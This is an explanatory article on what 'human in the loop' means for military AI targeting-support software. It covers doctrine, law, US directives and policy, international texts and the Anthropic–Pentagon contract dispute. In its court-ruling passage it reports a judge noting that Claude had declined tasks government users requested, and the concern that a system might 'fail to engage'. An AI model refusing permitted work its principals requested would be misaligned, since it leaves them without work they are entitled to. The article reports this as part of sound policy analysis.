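# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI decision-support systems: what the phrase means and what the evidence shows

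## How a targeting decision is made and where AI enters it

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a process may not take its next step until a person has acted. In military affairs, the phrase mostly concerns decisions about whom or what to attack, because software now does part of the work leading up to them. This software, called an AI decision-support system, analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations, in this case about targets, but does not release weapons itself. Project Maven in the United States and Gospel and Lavender in Israel are among the best-known examples. Governments that use these systems generally say that people still make the decisions.

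Armed forces used decision-support software long before machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that the older programs follow fixed rules and return the same answer to the same input. For example, such a program can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine-learning programs extract statistical patterns from large sets of examples, and users often cannot trace how a program got its result from the input. These programs are attractive largely because they can process large amounts of data. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, and before such programs existed, people had to go through the footage by eye.

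### The targeting cycle

Ekelhof (2018) argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that to understand human control over weapons, one should start from how armed forces actually choose targets. They use a targeting cycle, which starts with a commander's objective, moves through finding, checking and approving a target, and ends with the attack and an assessment of its effects. The cycle varies between armed forces. The 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* has six phases, and American doctrine has much the same six.

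In phase 1, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, approves broad sets of targets and sets the level of civilian harm it will permit in the operation. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the whole operation, decides what the attacks should achieve. AI seems to play little part in this phase so far. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judged that its use at this level was more an aspiration than a reality, though they acknowledge that wargaming software may influence objectives indirectly.

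Phase 2, target development, gives software far more to do. Intelligence analysts identify an object, locate it, and work out what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Software can find objects in drone or satellite images, combine the images with phone locations and intercepted messages, and propose targets. It can propose people too: a program can flag someone whose daily movements correlate with those of people the analysts already suspect. The result is a target nomination, a proposal to attack a person or object that has yet to go through legal review and approval. (NATO staff use the word for a later moment, when a target has already passed a legal check and goes forward for approval. In writing about AI it usually has the earlier sense.)

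Several people then check the analysts' work. Intelligence staff review the accuracy of the evidence, and NATO wants a headquarters at least one level above the task force to coordinate that review. The commander or a delegate then chairs a validation board that includes operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The legal adviser can request more intelligence before giving advice, but the commander remains responsible for the decision. Validated targets go on a list, sometimes with restrictions on the method or timing of an attack. Protected objects go on a separate no-strike list.

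In phase 3, targeting officers match a weapon to the target, and certified analysts estimate the likely civilian harm from the target's surroundings, the type of weapon and the hour of the attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists artillery target selection and weapons pairing among the jobs that officials and companies have proposed for AI. Products can already do some of the jobs on that list. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition, and commentators who hope that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. These estimates inform the judgement of whether an attack is proportionate, because the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. NATO insists that its existing estimating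 methods "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement.

The commander's own decision comes in phase 4. Staff rank the nominated targets, and the commander approves the list, which then counts as a formal order to attack. If the expected civilian harm from an attack exceeds what the commander has authority to approve, the decision goes to someone more senior. Software can do the ranking, and a low-ranked target may never reach the commander. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a program that sets priorities influences which potential targets its users see and concentrate on.

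In phase 5, pilots, gun crews and drone operators carry out the attack. They must also decide whether to go ahead, because NATO requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive. Software can help them follow a moving target or check which weapons are available. In phase 6, analysts assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to attack again. AI can also support that assessment.

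The decision to attack is a long series of decisions, and a commander's approval comes late in it. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) places critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command and shows how they may influence one another. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate from Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that is roughly right, software that only helps analysts can still affect most of the process.

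### A truck, marked 0.85

Staff follow the full sequence in what NATO calls deliberate targeting, where they plan attacks on known targets ahead of time. Dynamic targeting, normally carried out within the current 24 hours, deals with targets that appear unexpectedly or that nobody located early enough to plan for. Staff still have to develop, validate and prioritise these targets, but with much less time, because a target such as a mobile missile launcher will usually move before a board can meet.

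In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road, and software marks one truck in the picture as a missile launcher with confidence 0.85. An officer must approve or reject this target nomination before it goes any further.

The 0.85 is a confidence output, which is a number, label or colour that a system attaches to a result to show how certain that result is. Another program might colour the truck amber or print "probable launcher" next to it. Systems can also rate people. Skynet, a data-analysis system of the US National Security Agency, reportedly scored people in Pakistan based on their phone records, giving high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that these scores informed drone strikes, but that the system was probably only one part of how the US identified targets.

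In the truck's case, the number concerns only the vehicle's identity. It does not indicate whether a family is walking past or whether the crew abandoned the launcher last week, so an officer who reads "0.85" as "85 per cent safe to strike" has misread it. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said at a conference panel, summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), that software that detects the shape of a tank has not made a legal judgement about whether anyone may attack that tank at that moment. A person has to establish the other facts and make that judgement.

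The kind of output also matters. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales, on the same panel, distinguished software that improves the user's picture of the situation from software that suggests what to do. He argued that a detection in a satellite image passes through several people who might catch a mistake, while a suggested action passes through fewer before it takes effect. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teaming, compared two ways to present suggestions. A system can show only the most probable option, or it can show several with the arguments for and against each, which makes it easier for the user to stay critical. The truck's label is a detection, but an "approve" button next to it makes it work much like a suggestion to act.

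### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, it attacks the lorry unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the result and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first path to harm direct and the second indirect. They also note that autonomous weapons operate in the attack phase, while decision support can be used at almost any stage of the targeting cycle.

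Blanchard and Bruun's own example shows why the distinction does not always hold. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which a human operator must order the launch, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the same hardware attacks the selected target independently. On their account, a system's class can therefore depend on its settings, its rules of engagement and its crew's orders. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer on the panel that Woodcock summarised, asked instead whether the algorithm can connect its data processing with the use of force, regardless of whether a human is in the loop. Patriot would count as a weapon in both modes under that test. Klonowska's test is easier to apply to a system before it is deployed, but Blanchard and Bruun's better reflects how the system is used in a particular operation.

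The distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon can also blur without any change to the machine. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrongly. A weapon that attacked all 100 without human approval would make 10 wrongful attacks. If an officer reviews the nominations and approves 99, at least 9 wrongful attacks still go ahead. This is formally decision support, with a human decision at every step, but its effects are very nearly those of an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the human who becomes a "passive approver", and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of people reduced to "rubber stamps".

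A high approval rate does not prove that an officer is approving nominations without thinking, because a very careful officer would also approve 99 of 100 nominations if the software were wrong only once. Telling careful review from automatic approval requires knowing whether the rejected nomination was the software's error and what the officer did before deciding. Even an officer who approves nearly everything can do things that a weapon acting alone cannot, such as wait ten minutes or ask a colleague, but the value of this depends on whether the officer ever does so.

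### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms classify these arrangements by what happens when people do nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot go on to its next step until a person acts, on the loop if it goes on by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if it goes on by itself and nobody can stop it. Patriot has a human in the loop in manual mode, and a human on the loop in auto-fire mode if the crew watches and can override the system. With a buried landmine, the human is out of the loop.

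If the officer did not respond, the strike on the truck would be rejected in the first arrangement and go ahead in the other two. But the three labels only describe where a person stands in the process, not how well that person does the job. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude from research on autonomy in weapons that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The labels also apply to only one step at a time. The officer may be in the loop for approving the truck as a target even though no human helped pick it out of the thousands of vehicles that the drone filmed.

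People who review a machine's advice can go wrong in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing something it failed to flag, because one relies on its output instead of checking, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion means rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is good. For example, a farmer might see a forecasting program miss one storm and go back to guessing from the sky, although the program's record is better than the farmer's own. A rule that merely puts a person in the loop doesn't guard against either error. Automation bias could still lead the officer to approve a strike on a vegetable lorry, and algorithm aversion could lead the officer to let a real launcher drive away and fire.

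Suppose the officer presses "approve" after two seconds without looking at the video. By the usual definition there was a human in the loop, because the process waited for a person to act and the officer did. The definition also fits if the officer replays the footage, asks an analyst for a second source, checks who else is on the road and calls the legal adviser. Hardly anyone who asks for a human in the loop can want both to count equally. What must the officer do, then, for a human to have been in the loop?

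## What laws, directives and contracts require

Rules about the officer's decision range from treaties to software contracts, and few contain the phrase "human in the loop". Only law-of-war rules apply to every attack, whatever the technology.

### The law of war

The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept that its basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which forms when states regularly act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

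The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Article 57, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they may not launch an attack that breaks the rule of proportionality. The same article contains the duty, which NATO passes on to its crews, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

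These duties apply to attacks whatever tools are used, so they cover attacks planned with decision-support software even though they don't mention it. Someone must do everything feasible to verify that the truck is a launcher. If the officer has the drone footage and twenty minutes to spare, relying on a label marked 0.85 doesn't meet that standard. If the launcher is about to fire, it might. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The law therefore requires less of the officer under time pressure, when mistakes are probably most likely.

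Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects, but it covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol therefore protects the people in the truck more clearly than the truck itself.

Neither Britain nor the United States has set a numerical threshold for how much doubt triggers the rule. If any doubt did, hardly any attack would be lawful, and 0.85 would certainly not suffice. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said that only substantial doubt counts, and only if it remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The American *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The Pentagon rewrote that passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected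 unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Courts assess these decisions by asking what a reasonable person in the attacker's place would have done. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal named the "reasonable military commander" as the measure of proportionality. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the information the attacker had. A commander can meet this standard and still kill the wrong people. For an officer relying on software, much would depend on what the officer knew about the software's past errors and what other evidence was available. An officer who had the video open in another window and didn't look at it would have difficulty meeting the standard.

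It is disputed whether any of this requires a human at a given step. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the duties fall on people, who cannot hand the legal judgement to a machine. The wording gives this some support, since planning, deciding and anticipating are things that humans do. The *Law of War Manual* agrees that the rules bind persons and not weapons. But a person can decide on an attack without examining each target. A commander who orders a well-tested system to destroy any launcher it finds in an empty stretch of desert has arguably planned the attack, decided on it and taken precautions. The Protocol makes humans responsible for attacks but does not say that a human must approve a target nomination. An officer who does approve one may rely on checks that analysts have already made.

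Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before adopting it. Lawyers disagree on whether this covers software that only proposes targets. If it does not, a state could adopt such software without this review.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most cited American text in this debate. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

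This rule governs design, so a weapon can satisfy it by making judgement possible, even if its operator exercises none on a given occasion. Other paragraphs govern conduct. People who authorise or operate these weapons must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement. The screen must be understandable, show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source.

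The phrase about human judgement dates from the directive's first version, in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy of the new text that the revision had left the phrase unchanged and that American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the department had missed a chance to clear up an ambiguity.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself, without a human in the loop. The primer adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

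The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as engaging only targets that an operator has selected. A human is therefore in the loop for target selection. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" is too broad. Weapons that select targets themselves generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

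The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for human judgement still applies after a waiver, but senior officials no longer use the review to check that the weapon complies. Section 1061 of a defence authorisation text, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets out notification requirements for such waivers.

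The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems".

That last exclusion can determine whether the directive covers the software that labels the truck. If the drone filming the truck carries missiles and the operator who can fire them sees the label, the software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition of such weapons includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising them. An unarmed drone's label might instead go to a headquarters, where an officer approves the nomination, and a pilot attacks an hour later. The directive's plain wording probably does not cover the software here, although the program, the number and the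 possible mistake are the same.

The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons that contain AI, but it does not cover AI outside a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper, proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

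The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020, extend beyond weapons and do cover headquarters software. The first requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. Headquarters officers therefore also have a duty to use judgment, though again the only standard given is "appropriate".

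### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No revised text is publicly known, so the 2023 version is still the one to read.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of where the revision may go. The update should produce AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about human judgement, but it requires all AI in the national security agencies to be controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This requirement covers decision support as well as weapons, but a person who monitors and corrects a system is on the loop rather than in it.

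Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, traced part of the difficulty to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may try to settle some of this in the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate draft contained rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, and would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills its personnel need to keep. The House draft was less detailed and would require the Pentagon to revise its directive with many of the same issues in mind. Neither draft was law at the time, and final passage was uncertain.

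The Pentagon has been adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included a project to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) in battle management and decision support. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

The American doctrine on joint targeting is the document closest to the officer's work. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April without publishing it, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes from it. The doctrine describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous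 systems. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Asked about the new edition, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Hegseth told the Senate in 2026 that humans make the decisions.

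These assurances go further than the written rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in every loop, and "critical" has no public definition in this context, so approving the truck might count as a critical decision while picking it out of the traffic might not. The statements may still be accurate, since a department's practice can be stricter or laxer than its rules. Documents and statements are good evidence of what an institution has promised, but finding out whether the officer watched the footage would require the logs, an investigation or a witness.

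### The nuclear commitment

The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* makes a firmer commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

Unlike the phrase about appropriate judgement, this wording identifies the decision, the person who makes it and the kinds of action that need a human. Because it includes the word "informing", it covers decision support as well as weapons. A program that warns of incoming missiles or ranks the President's options helps to inform the decision even if it cannot launch anything, so a human must come between its output and the President wherever that step is critical. Someone still has to decide which actions are critical, and the human's task is no more clearly defined here than elsewhere.

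Whether the promise still holds is less clear. The Biden administration repeated it in October 2024, as a prohibition in the framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum. The rescission also covers "associated guidance", so the prohibition was probably rescinded too. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex that may.

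Congress put a related policy into the defence authorisation act for 2025, a statute that a president cannot rescind. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. This protects the execution of an order but doesn't clearly protect the stage before it, when software may shape what the President believes is happening. It is unclear whether the present administration still holds to the fuller wording of 2022.

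### Britain and the international texts

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the weapon's operation beforehand. The second option needs no human in the loop at the moment of attack.

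The ministry's ethical principles for AI apply throughout British defence, including to decision-support systems. They require clear human responsibility for each system and clear means for people to control it during its life. In 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules, Joint Service Publication 936, which provide for senior officers who answer for AI in their organisations. An official can therefore find out who is responsible for a target-nomination program. The principles do not specify what the program's operator should check.

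The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It has a wider scope, because its definition of AI includes software that is good at "generating recommendations", a description that fits the truck's label. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and to train the people who use it, or who approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Directive 3000.09 has no such provision on automation bias.

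The declaration has no legal force. The February 2023 version included a commitment to human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The text no longer included that commitment when the first group of states endorsed it in November.

States have spent more than a decade discussing binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The draft under negotiation in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A treaty based on this draft would not cover most decision-support systems, such as a program that nominates a truck as a target and then waits for an officer to decide.

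No such treaty is close. The CCW's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

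The CCW decides by consensus, so wide support is not enough to adopt binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and any one of them could have blocked it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Few binding rules cover decision support, so a company's contract could in principle add limits. The best-known attempt to write limits into such a contract concerned uses other than decision support.

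Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic's position was that the law left too much open. Hegseth insisted that the company permit any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, which would have made the law, as the department read it, the only limit.

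Neither position had much to do with decision support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both target selection and the attack. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons. Anthropic's clause would not have prohibited Claude from helping to nominate the truck as a target as long as an officer then approved the nomination, even if the officer spent only two seconds on it.

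The talks broke down. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. He also moved to bar defence contractors from working with Anthropic, and the company sued.

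OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published part of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. It may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a human to approve.

The second prohibition matters more for decision support, because approving a target is a high-stakes decision. But both clauses depend on existing rules. Where targeting procedure requires a commander's approval, the contract forbids the AI to replace the commander. Where no rule requires approval, as is often the case under Directive 3000.09, the contract adds no such requirement. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive would not weaken the agreement.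 It also argues that its models will run only in the cloud, while an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Decision-support software can run in a distant data centre, so the cloud-only limit does not rule it out.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, sided with Anthropic in its challenge to the broader federal restrictions. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation two to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. That ruling let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and from defence contract work.

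The majority's reasoning bears on whether companies can enforce human control. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic could train its contractual limits into the model, and that Claude had already declined tasks that government users requested. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the statute at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

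NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier can still ask for a clause requiring human approval of targets. Under this policy, however, it could not make the software stop working when nobody gives that approval, so compliance would depend on the department.

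### The texts compared

| Text | Human act required | Reach to decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war (Additional Protocol I and custom) | Those who plan or decide on an attack do everything feasible to verify the target and weigh the civilian harm; no fixed step | Yes, as part of planning any attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of judgement; an operator selects the targets of semi-autonomous weapons | Only where the software is part of a weapon system |
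| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | Personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care | Yes |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | People can monitor systems and correct them; no prior approval | Yes |
| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026, unpublished) | A human initiates actions at present; AI may do so in future, with human monitoring | Yes |
| US nuclear commitment (2022) | A human is in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Yes, for nuclear use; present status unclear |
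| British policy (2022, 2024) | "Context-appropriate" involvement in weapons; clear human responsibility for all AI | Yes, through the general principles |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Use within a human chain of command; training against automation bias | Yes, but without legal force |
| CCW draft (2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No, if a human must approve each target |
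| Anthropic's proposed terms | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No |
| OpenAI's agreed terms | Whatever human control or approval existing rules already require | Only where those rules require a human's approval |

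## What the phrase leaves open, and attempts to make it exact

A defence ministry's announcement that its target-nomination software has a human in the loop is too little to judge whether that person could stop a mistake. For the truck marked 0.85, one would also want to know:

- Which decision waits for the person? It could be nominating the truck, ranking it against other targets, approving it or releasing the weapon.
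- Who is the person? An image analyst, a legal adviser and a commander know different things and have different authority.
- What is on the screen? It may be the drone video, a still picture with a box around the truck, or only the label and the number.
- How much time is there, and can the person get more?
- What can the person refuse, and at what cost? An officer may have every right to reject a nomination but rarely do so because each rejection needs a written justification.
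- Does the person judge the truck by itself or as one line in a batch?
- Does silence count as consent? Under the usual definition it doesn't, but some writers also use the phrase for systems that go ahead unless someone objects.

### Four humans, four loops

Four armed forces could answer these questions differently and all truthfully report that they keep a human in the loop. Suppose that in the first, an analyst replays the footage of every vehicle the software flags, compares it with older pictures of the road, and nominates the vehicle or drops it. In the second, the software nominates targets and an officer approves a list of fifty, with the truck on line 31. In the third, a commander decides before the operation that anything the software marks as a launcher with a score of 0.80 or above counts as approved. In the fourth, an operator at a weapon console sees "Launcher, 0.85. Confirm?"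 and presses a key.

The commander's case counts as "human in the loop" only on a generous reading, where "the loop" means the whole operation rather than the decision about this truck. The process waits for the commander once and then continues without waiting for anyone.

These people can catch different errors:

| Error | Analyst with the footage | Officer with a list of fifty | Commander with a cut-off | Operator with a prompt |
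|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck carries vegetables | Probably, if the footage shows it | Only with pictures and enough time | No | Only with a separate view of the truck |
| The crew abandoned the launcher last week | Perhaps, from older pictures | Perhaps, from other intelligence | No | Unlikely |
| A family walks past just before the attack | No, the check comes too early | No, for the same reason | No | Yes, with live video |
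| The software mislabels every lorry with a crane | Perhaps, after seeing several | Perhaps, if the entries look oddly alike | Yes, if test results reveal it beforehand | Unlikely |
| A real launcher scores only 0.60 | Only by searching footage that the software did not flag | No, if the list leaves it out | Only by lowering the cut-off for everything | No, because no prompt appears |

The commander cannot catch an error specific to this truck, but is the only one of the four who decides how many vegetable trucks to put at risk to hit more launchers. The operator may know the least about the truck but has the most recent view of the road. With half an hour for the list, the officer has 36 seconds per target.

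An armed force could use all four people in sequence, and the targeting cycle already does something like this. This would catch more errors, provided each person checks something new. If the officer approves the list because an analyst has seen it, and the operator confirms because the officer has approved it, the analyst's review is the only check, even though several humans are in the loop.

### Ambiguous, vague or simply missing

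The gaps in the phrase are of different kinds, and a drafter would have to fix them differently.

"Human in the loop" has several distinct meanings. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of how people take part in running AI systems, finds that computer scientists sometimes use the phrase for a person who labels the training examples that a learning program is least certain about. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read this as requiring a human in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that the "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act is structurally different from having a human in the loop.

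Military usage is no more uniform. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, counts operators as in the loop even if they only choose from a list of targets. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes James Baker, who wrote that a human is always in the loop because humans write the code and choose to deploy the system. DiNapoli contrasts this with the view of former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. Baker would therefore count the commander who sets a cut-off as in the loop, but Rasmussen would not. A definition would settle whether that commander is in the loop and whether silence counts as consent.

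The word "review" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. Two seconds without looking at the video is not a review and twenty minutes with a second source is, but no particular second marks the change. A definition does not remove this problem, because any minimum time drafters set will be somewhat arbitrary, and giving examples instead leaves the remaining cases to judgement.

Most of the questions about the truck arise because the phrase leaves information out, not because it is ambiguous or vague. No interpretation of the word "loop" will settle whether the officer gets the video, whether refusing harms a career, or whether the truck is presented alone or in a batch of fifty. Somebody has to write these details down. The phrase also sets no time requirement, and a drafter who adds "sufficient time" replaces a missing requirement with a vague one.

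### The case against "the loop"

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by where a human stands in relation to a loop. He points out that people can draw the loop in more than one place. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and a driver using it can be described in two ways while doing exactly the same things. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop, only watching, if the process is keeping the distance.

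The US Air Force is developing an unmanned "loyal wingman" to fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot will assign it tasks and leave it to carry them out. If the wingman leaves its task to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot, whether the pilot's earlier instruction puts a human in the loop depends on where the loop begins. DiNapoli expects such cases to become more common as general-purpose AI takes over jobs that separate programs used to do.

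DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person contributes. He borrows a list of nine roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. A human may be there to correct errors, to slow the process down, to take the blame, or as a "warm body" to preserve a job. A person in any of the nine roles counts as a human in the loop. His military example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator described the job as just pressing a button to authorise the weapon, in about the shortest time in which a person can react.

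DiNapoli also argues that focusing on the last human in the process draws attention away from the people who designed it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy's report blamed the crew for complacency, overconfidence and poor compliance with procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The mode in use let one station take over the steering from another unilaterally. Control passed to another station by accident, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but the people who developed and deployed the system faced no known consequences. The accident involved neither AI nor targeting, but it shows why having trained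 people at the controls is little evidence that the controls let them do their job.

Some of the article's arguments are less persuasive. DiNapoli objects that the loop metaphor defines humans' position relative to the machine when the machine should be subordinate to them, but a better metaphor would not give the officer more time or a clearer picture. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* also promises a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, which contradicts his claim that the loop exists nowhere in Pentagon policy.

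Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most deployed decision systems contain no loop. They find a real loop in early engineering diagrams of remotely controlled machines, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor, and the sensor picks up the result. A person who monitors the controller and can reprogram it is literally in the loop.

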